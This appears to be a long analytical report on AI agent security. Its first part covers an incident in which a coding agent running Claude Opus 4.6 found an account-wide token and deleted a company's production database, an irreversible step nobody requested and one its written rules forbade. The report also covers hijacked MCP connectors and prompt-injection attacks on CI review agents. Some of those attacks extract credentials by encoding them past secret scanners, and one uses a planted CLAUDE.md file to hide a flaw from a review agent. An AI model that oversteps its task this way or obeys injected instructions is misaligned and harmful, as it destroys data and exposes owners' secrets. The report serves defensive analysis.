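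Crane wrote that Railway gave no warning that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. This token had account scope, the broadest kind. He conceded that Railway's token-creation process had not made the choice obvious, and wrote that "the path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required.

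Railway's *Public API*, the company's guide for developers, describes the four kinds of credential. The last column applies them to Crane's case.

| Credential | What it reaches | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user may do, in every workspace | No |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Not if it covered PocketOS's workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if limited to staging |
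| OAuth | What the user approves on a consent page | Depends on what the user approved |

Crane was therefore wrong to say that no token could be limited to one environment. But the three tokens that users create in the dashboard differ in where they work, and none lets the user choose which actions to allow. A company's public web domains normally belong to its production environment, so a project token for that environment might have handled the domains and still been able to delete the database. Railway did not say which of its narrower tokens would have suited Crane's task.

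Posts in Railway's support forum help explain why people ended up with the broad token. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer posting as jjao had tried a workspace token, unaware that it differed from an account token. A reply explained that the job needed an account token. In an older thread, a user named pascal found that Railway rejected some queries made with a project token, even though they concerned a service the token covered. Such errors give users a practical reason to choose the broad token, which always works.

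Abdelwahab promised to look again at how Railway presents the choice of token. By August 2026 Railway was telling users to choose the narrowest token that does the job. The kinds of token were the same in December, and a user who selects "No workspace" still creates a token with access to the whole account.

### Two ways to delete a volume

Railway had already built a protection against accidental deletion. Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains that when a user deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, who can cancel it. Only an administrator can delete a volume this way, and anyone who has set up two-factor login must also use it to confirm the deletion.

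Through the API, a valid token was enough, and the deletion took effect at once. The two routes could differ because, in the code from the earlier post, the function that deletes a volume waits 48 hours if the caller asks for a delay and otherwise deletes it immediately.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later called the API route a "legacy endpoint", but in mid-April Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still presented it as the way to delete a volume. It included a warning that the deletion was permanent. Crane complained that nothing in the token-creation process pointed to that danger.

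Railway's support staff also knew of the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). The customer used the same API call to delete one of the volumes, but chose the wrong one and lost the production data. The post describes this as the customer's own mistake and mentions no agent.

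The customer asked whether Railway had any copy of the data, even one kept for its own infrastructure. An employee replied that the documented 48-hour window "only applies to deletions made through the Railway dashboard UI". The employee did not mention any other copy, and the thread does not show whether the customer got the data back. Railway's system later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it for some time.

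Railway therefore had a report of serious data loss from this default before the PocketOS incident made it widely known. The 13 April case also weakens the explanation that the agent's strange behaviour caused the PocketOS loss. That behaviour explains why the agent sent the request, but a tired engineer could have sent the same one.

### Recovery and the new defaults

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. Good news came on Sunday, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Cooper said his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, but PocketOS went about two days without its recent data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete.

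The recovery also showed that part of Crane's first account was wrong. He had concluded that the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the volume itself, and Railway's documentation did warn that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab explained, however, that the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not the customer has set up any. A customer looking at the dashboard could not have known that a recoverable copy existed. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper said which copy Railway used.

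Railway changed its code within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the new rule and explicitly linked it to an agent that had found an account-wide token on a developer's machine. Neither the changelog nor Abdelwahab's post mentioned the customer of 13 April.

| Setting | On 24 April 2026 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume in the dashboard | 48 hours to undo | 48 hours to undo |
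| Deleting a volume through the API | Immediate | 48 hours to undo |
| Backups of a deleted volume | Disappeared from the dashboard at once | Railway delays their deletion too |
| Wiping a volume (emptying it) | Deletes its backups | Deletes its backups |
| Account token | Full access to the account | Full access to the account |

The delay is a good default because it works no matter how the agent behaves. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message. That would stop more mistakes, but it would also stop every unattended script that deletes volumes for good reason. A delay lets those scripts keep running and gives somebody two days to notice an error, and Crane noticed this one within minutes.

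The undo window helps only if a person sees the email. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, posted in August, a customer using the name meirelon described trying repeatedly to delete a volume. Railway reported success each time, but the volume was still there. Railway had scheduled the deletion and emailed a restoration link, but its success message didn't include the delay. The dashboard didn't show the volume because it wasn't attached to any service. If the deletion had been a mistake, the email would have been the only obvious way to find out.

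Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward." That is true of the particular API call, but Railway's customers can lose data in other ways. In May a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss* offered the 48-hour window for a deleted volume but apparently not for a wiped one, and added that customers have to turn on regular backups for each service. Another customer, tlonny, had raised the loss of backups well before the PocketOS deletion, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. By August 2026 Railway was explaining that its volume backups protect against mistakes in the data and that customers need separate exports in case they lose the volume.

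### Can Railway's MCP server stop an agent going rogue?

Abdelwahab's post also promoted Railway's hosted MCP server as a safer option for agents. Users log in through the browser, choose which workspaces and projects to share, and keep no tokens on disk. He wrote that because the server offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

Railway's hosted server gives agents a fixed list of tools. In December 2026 the list in Railway's documentation had no tool for deleting a volume, so an agent confined to that server could not have repeated the PocketOS call directly. But it did include tools that delete a service's backups, reset a database password and restore a database to an earlier time. An agent that misunderstands its task can do damage with any of these.

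Two other tools allow more than the list suggests. One, railway-agent, passes a request in ordinary language to Railway's own AI agent, which can change how services are set up. Railway says this agent sets destructive changes aside for the user to review. The other tool, accept-deploy, applies these changes. A coding agent with both tools could in principle request a destructive change and then approve it.

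The host application is supposed to prevent this by asking the user to confirm. Railway marks destructive tools as such, and "Clients that respect these hints will prompt for confirmation." The entry for Railway's connector in Anthropic's directory describes destructive actions as gated behind explicit confirmation, but this is true only if the client respects the hints. Majeed and colleagues found that most of the host applications they examined do not wait for approval before a tool call.

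Railway also ships a local MCP server, which does have a tool for removing volumes. The tool first returns a preview, then requires a second call that includes a confirmation. In April, a preview might have shown the agent that the volume belonged to production. But the agent can supply the confirmation itself, so no person has to approve the removal.

The default connection has become more convenient since April and, in one respect, less restrictive. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced in September that the command for starting an MCP server now connects to the hosted server and uses the login already stored for Railway's command-line tool. Users who connect through OAuth can still limit the agent to selected projects, but Railway describes no such option for the default connection. The server also does not accept project tokens, the narrowest kind in the dashboard, because Railway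 wants to know which user is responsible for each request.

A larger weakness is that the tool list restricts only an agent that has no other access to Railway's API. Cursor's agent could run commands and read files on the developer's machine, so it could have bypassed the MCP server and used the same token. Abdelwahab's claim comes closest to being true for a chat application that cannot access the user's files and can reach only a test project. Railway advises users to keep the MCP server away from critical environments where possible.

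### Why tokens lie on disk

Nobody is there to log in for a script that runs overnight, so the developer saves a long-lived token where the script can find it. Early MCP connectors worked in much the same way. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, reported unencrypted keys in the setup of many connectors, including official ones for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. MCP had just added OAuth, but many of the services people wanted to connect accepted only long-lived keys.

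Trail of Bits found that these keys reached the disk in two ways. Most were stored in configuration files, and on a Mac, every user and program on the machine could read the file that Claude Desktop used. Users typed others into a chat, and the application saved the text in a log. Cursor and Windsurf stored such logs with similarly open permissions. One connector for the design service Figma took a key from the chat and wrote it to a file that any other user could read.

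The researchers were worried about theft, for example by malware or another user of a shared computer, and some of their remedies would not have helped PocketOS. They suggested tightening file permissions, but a coding agent normally runs under the developer's own account and can read whatever the developer can. Keeping the token in the operating system's encrypted credential store would have helped more, at least if the system required the developer's approval before releasing it. The researchers also recommended short-lived tokens with narrow scopes.

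Some of this has since happened. Railway users can now connect an agent without pasting a key into the editor's configuration, and Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after one hour, although an application can renew them. But the command-line tool still stores a login on the machine, and scripts still need tokens. Crane's token was unrelated to MCP, so it would have remained in its file even if the connector had been perfectly configured.

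Moving credentials off the laptop creates a different risk. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway and decrypted stored variables, settings where customers often keep keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that the attackers had stolen a credential meant only for building customers' software, but another internal system also accepted it. Railway, like Crane, had given a credential more access than its job required. On 21 October Railway cancelled every user session and token, including any tokens forgotten in customers' files.

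### Who should have prevented it?

PocketOS, Railway's customer, left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one customer thought people would be fine if they did not leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the deletion partly to the decision to let an agent near production. Both criticisms are partly fair, and PocketOS is more clearly at fault for the missing copy. But Crane had assigned the agent a task in staging and did not know what the token could do. Cooper's statement that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a fully permissioned token is misleading, since Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found it.

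Cursor, the agent vendor, ran the command and could have asked for approval first. Crane quotes Cursor's promise of guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production environments, and lists earlier cases in which its agent ignored instructions to stop. He does not say in his post whether he had let Cursor run commands without approval. If he had, the case against Cursor is weaker, though a company that advertises such guardrails should expect users to rely on them. A filter would also have had to recognise that an ordinary web request was a deletion.

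**The model developer.** Claude Opus 4.6 took an irreversible step that nobody had requested, despite written rules against it. Crane had deliberately paid for Anthropic's leading model, so he could not have avoided the problem by buying a better one. Newer models have made similar mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups restored only part of the data.

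**The service provider.** Railway set the defaults that allowed one bad request to cause the apparent loss of everything. Its defence is that scripts rely on the API doing what an authenticated caller asks, and that it had documented the deletion as permanent. But Railway already had a working undo window, knew from the 13 April case that the API skipped it, and extended it to the API within days once the PocketOS story spread. Of the four parties, Railway could have prevented the loss most easily, and its fix protects customers whatever agent or model they use.

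Railway was also the only one of the three vendors to respond publicly. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion, and Hughes-Castleberry wrote in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that Live Science had asked Anthropic for comment and was still waiting. Crane had contacted lawyers before the data was restored. Whether PocketOS could recover damages from any of the three vendors depends on its contracts and the applicable law.

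## Connectors that change after they are approved

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token nobody had meant to give it. Users can also lose control of a connector they knowingly approved if someone changes it later. The host application has to tie each approval to something it can check later, such as the connector's name, its configuration entry or a package version. Anything else can change without triggering a new approval prompt.

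In 2025, the coding editor Cursor did not ask for approval again when a connector's launch command changed. In another case that year, involving the email package postmark-mcp, the change was in the connector's own code, which the host application does not inspect.

### Cursor's one-time approval

Cursor lets a team keep its MCP configuration in a shared repository, so that everyone who opens the project gets the same connectors. The first time a programmer opened a project with a new connector, Cursor asked for approval. After that it checked only the connector's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, a report for the security company Check Point, showed how an attacker could use this:

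1. Someone with write access to the repository adds a connector with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the connector.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the connector's name.
4. The colleague downloads the latest version of the project, and Cursor runs the new command without asking. It does so again every time the colleague opens the project.

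The colleague had approved one harmless command, but the attacker could now run any program with the colleague's permissions. Developers' machines often hold source code and cloud credentials.

An attacker needed write access to do this. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official CVE record, scores the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and rates the required privileges as high. But one stolen developer account could have been enough to reach every colleague who had approved the connector.

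Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Every version up to 1.2.4 was vulnerable. Cursor left the flaw out of its release notes, so users who read only those had no reason to update quickly. The CVE record followed on 1 August with a link to an advisory in Cursor's repository, and Check Point published its report on 5 August. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation in its 4 August assessment, and Check Point named no victims.

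Charikov and colleagues found that in Cursor 1.3, any change to the configuration, even an added space, brings the prompt back. This fixes the vulnerability they reported. But an entry often just names a script or package, whose contents can change while the entry stays the same. Cursor would not show the new prompt in that case.

### How postmark-mcp copied users' email

Companies use Postmark to send email from their apps, such as receipts and password resets. On 15 September 2025 a developer using the name phanpak uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, the JavaScript package registry. The package let an agent send email through the user's Postmark account. Version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team. The update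 added one line of code that made the developer's address a hidden recipient (BCC) of every message.

Users had already agreed to let the connector send email, so the new line of code needed no further permission. The agent supplied the visible parts of a message, and the connector's code then added the extra address. A user who read every approval prompt would probably have seen nothing unusual. A narrower token would not have helped either, because the connector needed permission to send email. Since the hidden copies went out through Postmark's own service, a firewall that allowed only traffic to Postmark would have let them through.

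The security company Koi found the change when the software it sells, which monitors packages for new behaviour, flagged version 1.0.16. Koi's researchers then read the code and contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but the copies already on users' machines kept working.

Users had no repaired version to install. In its public warning, Postmark told them to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. On 26 September, the software-security company Snyk published an advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), covering version 1.0.16 and all later versions. The advisory lists no CVE, so a scan for CVE numbers could have missed the package, as with LangFlow.

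Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* overstated what the line of code could do, reporting that it allowed the server to reset passwords. Koi had said only that the copied messages included password resets. This could still be serious, because someone who receives a copy of a reset link in time may be able to use it.

### An impostor with few confirmed facts about victims

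Reports differed on how the package was connected to Postmark. The Hacker News (2025) wrote that the package copied an official Postmark Labs library on GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine described the original as a project by Jabal Torres, a technical marketing designer at Postmark. Koi called the npm package an impersonation but also wrote about a "legitimate developer" who had betrayed his users.

Postmark said in its statement that the package was "not an official Postmark tool." The company had no part in developing it and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. The genuine project was on GitHub, and the name postmark-mcp was still free on npm. Anyone searching npm for Postmark's connector would have found phanpak's package under the name they expected. Postmark could have made the impersonation harder by claiming the name first.

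The release dates don't support Koi's account of the case as a betrayal of trust built up over fifteen working versions. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but this developer published all fifteen harmless versions within about two days, so few people can have come to rely on them. Many of the package's users probably installed a version that already copied their email. Their mistake was to trust an impostor in the first place. Only the earliest users approved a harmless connector that later changed.

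The number of victims is unknown. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were affected. It assumed each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. Some of these downloads were probably made by automated systems or repeated by the same company, and some must have been of the harmless versions.

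Neither Koi nor Postmark named an organisation whose email had reached the developer, but given what the code did, there may well have been some. Any harm would also have extended to the people those organisations wrote to, who had never chosen the connector.

### How often applications ask

A host application can also ask the user before each tool call, and 37.2% of the applications studied by Majeed and colleagues do. The researchers searched GitHub with 46 queries up to June 2026, then used one language model to identify the host applications and another to classify their controls. They checked 30 applications by hand and found that 96.5% of the labels were correct.

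Developers handle approval in different ways. The application 5ire lets the user allow a tool always, only once or never. The coding tool code-cli stops for approval before every tool call unless the user changes the setting. AstrBot has a dashboard switch for each server, and once a server is on, its tools run without further approval.

AstrBot's approach is more common. In 40.0% of the applications, users can switch servers or tools on and off and the application keeps a log, but it never prompts them to approve individual calls. Switching on a connector therefore approves everything it does later, much as in the old version of Cursor. Another 20.0% have neither a switch nor a prompt.

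Majeed and colleagues recorded whether each application's code contained an approval prompt, not whether the prompt was on by default. The share of applications in this sample that prompt for approval by default therefore can't be much above 37.2%, and it may be well below.

A missing prompt is also less worrying in some of these applications. About 31% of the sample are either software that manages MCP servers or tools for testing AI systems, rather than assistants for end users. A program that passes messages between other programs may have no user to prompt.

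The study also helps explain why a package like postmark-mcp is hard to clean up. Most applications keep their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those call the file *mcp.json*, so a security team can't find every installed connector by searching for one file name. Snyk listed postmark-mcp and many connectors have CVEs, so the paper's claim that there is "no vulnerability database for MCP servers" is too strong. But an application without a standard configuration file is harder to check against those lists.

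### Approval fatigue and "always allow"

A prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. Invariant Labs and Supabase both warned that users stop paying attention to prompts, but neither gave a figure for how often this leads to harm.

The warning is still plausible. An agent may call tools dozens of times in one task, and almost all of the calls are harmless. Someone who has approved forty requests to read project files is unlikely to study the next one. Cursor's repaired check can make this worse, because its prompt about an added space looks much like its prompt about a new command.

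"Always allow" spares the user repeated approval prompts, but it makes one approval cover later uses of the tool. Its safety depends on what the application stores with that approval. If it stores only the tool's name, the permission remains in force even if what the tool does changes completely. A safer version would cover a limited action, such as reading files in one folder, and would expire when the tool's description changed.

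Developers can also reserve approval prompts for actions that are hard to undo, as Supabase does with its confirmation form for destructive commands. Fewer prompts should make each one more noticeable. Sending an email would probably still require approval, but a postmark-mcp user would have approved a message whose hidden recipient did not appear in the prompt.

### Deadbugz: new instructions after the third call

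In August 2026 someone tried to spread a connector designed to appear harmless until it had passed a short test. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a Pillar Security report, describes the connector, a server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, began returning different tool descriptions. These instructed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide this from the user.

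The server did not need its own access to these files. A tool description can also affect how the agent uses harmless tools from other connectors in the same application, according to *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025). An agent with a file-reading tool could therefore have used it to fetch the keys.

MCP makes such changes easy, because a server can notify the client that its tool list has changed, and the client then fetches the new one. This is useful when a developer adds a tool, but it also lets a server replace the text that the user's agent relies on. Fogel points to an earlier demonstration, by Invariant Labs in April 2025, in which a server offered a harmless tool and later changed its description to make an agent send out the user's WhatsApp history.

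The attacker mainly used GitHub to distribute the connector. Over 74 minutes on 10 August, one account opened 23 pull requests on unrelated AI and developer-tool projects. Of these, 17 added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden script that someone would first have had to put on the user's machine, and two were requests for a listing in a directory. When Fogel checked, maintainers had closed 19 and left four open, and GitHub showed none as merged.

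Fogel connected to the live server with harmless requests, saw its instructions change, and matched them to the public source code. This is good evidence that the delayed change works. Fogel reported no agent that obeyed the new instructions and no user who lost credentials, so the campaign may have harmed nobody. But a reviewer who tried each of the two tools once would have made only two calls and seen nothing wrong.

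### What registries check

During its STDIO research, OX Security got a test entry into nine of eleven registries. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a later summary by OX, says that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry, which leaves one registry unaccounted for. OX calls the entry "malicious", but it was a trial, and its acceptance doesn't show that anyone would have installed the connector.

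Attackers have exploited the same kind of weakness. The security company Straiker described a copied connector for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, that installed password-stealing software. Victims could find it through a GitHub search, a registry or other people's recommendations. Straiker listed samples from as late as the end of January 2026.

The official MCP Registry mainly checks names. It stores a description of each server and a pointer to its code or web address, but not the code itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers have to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. This rule would have kept Phanpak from publishing under Postmark's domain, but Phanpak could still have listed a server called postmark-mcp under a personal GitHub account, and users would have had to notice the difference.

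The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that hold the code and the marketplaces that reuse its listings. The registry is still a preview, and Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, they mark it as deleted and normally leave its description available. Each marketplace decides whether to drop the server.

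This division of work is reasonable for a small project, but each party can assume that another has done the checking. For instance, the registry relies on npm, which hosted postmark-mcp until the developer deleted it.

Anthropic's connector directory, which serves all Claude products, has two labels. Anthropic reviews "verified" connectors for security, reliability and compatibility, while "community" connectors only have to pass automated checks. Both work the same way once a user connects them. Anthropic's checklist for developers covers how a server behaves and how its tools are named, divided and described. In another version of the directory page, Anthropic cautions that "Verification isn’t a security audit" and explains that Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a chat. A user may therefore receive a suggestion for a connector that no one at Anthropic has examined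 in depth.

After publication, developers can see their server's health and usage on a dashboard, according to Anthropic's submission guide. Anthropic warns users that developers can add, remove or change a connector's tools at any time, and advises them to watch for unexpected changes in the tools' behavior. Few users could do this well, because the tool descriptions go to the host application and most people never see them.

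A stricter review before listing would probably stop crude fakes. It would not have caught a change like the one in postmark-mcp, whose first fifteen versions were harmless. It could also have missed Deadbugz unless the reviewer read the source code or made enough calls.

### What each remedy misses

Security researchers and vendors have proposed several ways to make an approval apply only to what the user approved. The table shows how they apply to the three cases.

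| Remedy | Cursor's replaced command | postmark-mcp | Deadbugz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again when the configuration entry changes | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fixed version | Misses it | Protects only users who already had a harmless version | Misses it |
| Signed package | Misses it | Helps if the user checks who signed it | Misses it |
| Ask again when a tool's description changes | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
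| Ask before each tool call | Misses it | Misses it | May reveal an attempt to read a key file |

A configuration with a fixed version names one exact release of a package, so the application doesn't move to a newer one by itself. The official Model Context Protocol registry supports this by not letting publishers change the details of a published version or enter a range of versions for a package. For connectors that come as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, the registry also accepts a digest, a fingerprint of the image's exact contents.

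A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept their email private, but someone who first installed the package a few days later would have pinned a malicious version. Pinning would not have prevented the change in Deadbugz either, because its code contained the hidden instructions from the start and the same version behaved differently after three calls.

Keeping a connector at one version also delays security fixes. Waiting a week or two before installing new releases is a compromise. Snyk's advisory on postmark-mcp appeared nine days after the malicious version, so users who waited two weeks would have avoided that version. The same wait before installing Cursor 1.3 would have left its users exposed for longer, so it makes sense to install urgent security fixes at once and delay other updates.

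A signature shows who published a package and that nobody has altered it since. This would protect users from an attacker who replaced the file on a download server, but not from the package's own author, who can sign a malicious update as easily as a good one. A signature from phanpak would at least have shown that the package did not come from Postmark, if the user or the application had compared the two names.

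Fogel recommends that host applications record a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves a server. If the definition later changes, the application should show the change and require a new approval before the tool can influence sensitive actions. This would have caught Deadbugz, as long as the application also checked the server's prompts (ready-made instructions that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools), because the server delivered its malicious text through those too.

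The main drawback of asking users to approve a connector again whenever it changes is that it interrupts them more often. Honest developers also reword descriptions and add tools, and users who see these prompts every week may approve them without reading. It would help to show only the words that changed, and to ask only when the connector or the agent's other tools can do something sensitive. Even then, the user has to judge whether the new wording is dangerous, and a careful attacker can make it look routine.

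A tool's new description also doesn't show what the code behind it does. The postmark-mcp tool could keep the same description while it copied the email. The check would have missed Cursor's replaced command because the host application runs the command before the connector has listed any tools.

Asking the user before each call works best when the dangerous step is a visible action. After Deadbugz changed its descriptions, an agent that followed them would have had to open a key file with another tool. The application would still have shown its own dialog box, despite the instruction to hide the request from the user, and a user who had asked for a text summary might have noticed it. But if the user had chosen "always allow" for reading files, the agent could have opened the file without asking.

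The most reliable check for postmark-mcp was to compare the new code with the old, which is roughly what Koi did. Koi's report also advertises its product, but the product did find the malicious line. Nobody outside the developer's company can make this comparison for a remote connector, because the code runs on the developer's machines.

The service that a connector links to can sometimes still detect the change. Koi told users to search their email logs for the hidden recipient, so the logs of sent messages held evidence of the theft. If an email service warned customers when one new address began to receive a copy of everything they sent, it could expose this kind of theft whichever connector they used.

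## Agents in code pipelines: documentation notes instead of advisories

Users of a flawed agent or connector can protect themselves only after somebody tells them about the flaw. Software vendors normally do this by publishing a security advisory, but vendors of AI agents don't always do so. In April 2026 a researcher showed how to steal credentials through three widely used agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies had paid rewards for the reports, but none had published an advisory.

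### How a vulnerability normally becomes public

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A researcher reports the flaw to the vendor in private, often through a platform such as HackerOne, where companies pay rewards called bug bounties.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix. The researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period, often about 90 days.
3. The vendor releases the fixed version along with a security advisory, a formal notice that gives the affected versions, the severity and the remedy.
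4. The vendor or another authorised organisation assigns a CVE number, and public databases list the flaw under it.
5. Security tools compare the affected versions with the software a company has installed, and warn the company if they match.

Google published an advisory for a flaw in its MCP Toolbox for Databases. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), the advisory covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. A company with one of those versions can get a warning from its scanner even if nobody there has opened Google's documentation since installing the software.

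A vendor that only edits its documentation skips the last three steps. New users may read the warning, but existing users have no reason to reread the page, and their scanners have nothing to match. In an advisory, the vendor can also tell owners to replace their keys and check whether anyone has already exploited the flaw, instructions that a general caution about risk rarely includes.

### Comment and Control

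The first of the three flaws was in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that runs in GitHub Actions and checks pull requests for security problems. As Guan (2026) explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker opens a pull request and writes instructions to the agent in its title.
2. The tool puts the title directly into the model's prompt.
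3. The agent follows the instructions and runs a command that lists the machine's running programs with their settings. These include the owner's Anthropic key and a GitHub token.
4. The tool posts the output on the pull request as a "security finding", where the attacker reads it.

Guan called the technique "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the term for the servers from which attackers direct hijacked machines. This attack doesn't need such a server because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) adds that the attacker can afterwards retitle the pull request something like "fix typo", close it and delete the agent's message.

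Guan then tried the same idea on other agents with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. One was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues on GitHub. The researchers added a fake section of "trusted content" to an issue. This overrode the agent's safety instructions, and the agent published its own Gemini key in a public reply.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections. It removed credentials from the environment in which the agent's commands run, scanned outgoing changes for secrets, and used a firewall to limit which websites the agent could contact. Guan got past all three because other programs on the machine still held the credentials, the agent encoded them so that the scanner did not recognise them, and it sent them out in a pull request on GitHub, which the firewall allowed. In this version of the attack, somebody has to assign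 the attacker's issue to Copilot, but the attacker's instructions are in text that GitHub does not display, so that person sees only a harmless request.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | October 2025 | After the Claude report | By March 2026 |
| Severity | 9.3 out of 10, raised to 9.4 | No score reported | No score reported; GitHub first saw no significant risk |
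| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Fix | Anthropic blocked one command | None reported | None reported; GitHub was "exploring" restrictions |
| Documentation | New security warning | No change reported | No change reported |
| Advisory or CVE by 15 April 2026 | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The last row comes from Lyons, whose questions none of the three vendors answered. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* also reported that none of them had published an advisory or assigned a CVE.

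Guan confirms the 9.4 score, the $100 and the edited documentation, and also mentions a code change that Lyons leaves out. Anthropic stopped the agent from running the command that had listed the credentials, but Guan points out that a different command reveals the same information.

GitHub closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report, paid the bounty in March and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation".

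Guan's attacks were demonstrations, but a related attack has caused real damage. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes "Clinejection", in which a planted issue was the first step towards taking over the release process of the coding tool Cline. Cline's post-mortem reports an unauthorised release of its package on 17 February 2026. Through such a release, an attack on one project's agent can reach everyone who installs the project's software.

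### Who would have seen Anthropic's warning?

In its new text, Anthropic said that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on pull requests they trust. It also recommended a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's workflow before it runs. Anyone who followed this advice would have been much safer.

But the setup instructions on the same page don't apply it. The sample configuration in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* comes first and runs the tool on every pull request. The approval setting is in a different part of GitHub, so copying the sample does not turn it on.

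Two features of the sample reduce the danger. It always loads the newest version of the tool, so users who copied it received Anthropic's code change automatically. It also uses GitHub's ordinary pull request trigger, and by default GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from a fork (a copy of the repository in someone else's account). A stranger's pull request should therefore not have reached the Anthropic key unless the owner had changed the trigger or the settings. Guan acknowledges this default and says that some public repositories override it. The Gemini attack needs no such change, because it starts from an issue.

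The missing advisory mattered most to people who had pinned the tool to one version, because an advisory would have told them when to move to a newer one. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly on a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack." Many of them had probably pinned a version as a precaution.

### GitInject: testing the attacks on live workflows

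Guan showed that each attack could work, but not how often such attacks succeed. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *GitInject*. Their program creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a vendor's workflow, submits the attack as an outsider would, checks the result, and then deletes the repository. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each one five times. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

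Where the researchers put their instructions made a large difference. When they put them in a pull request or issue, as Guan had done, six of nine models refused every attempt to steal credentials or influence a review. Seven of the nine obeyed instructions in a configuration file.

These files, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude and AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex, contain the project owner's instructions for an agent. The workflow downloads the proposed version of the project before the review starts, so if an attacker's pull request adds such a file, the agent reads it as the owner's instructions even though the owner has not accepted the change.

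In one test, the researchers submitted a security module with a subtle flaw, together with a CLAUDE.md file saying that a separate team reviewed that kind of code. Claude passed over the flaw, but found it when the file was absent. The attack needed no stolen key or forbidden command, so a secret scanner or firewall had nothing to catch. The same attack worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

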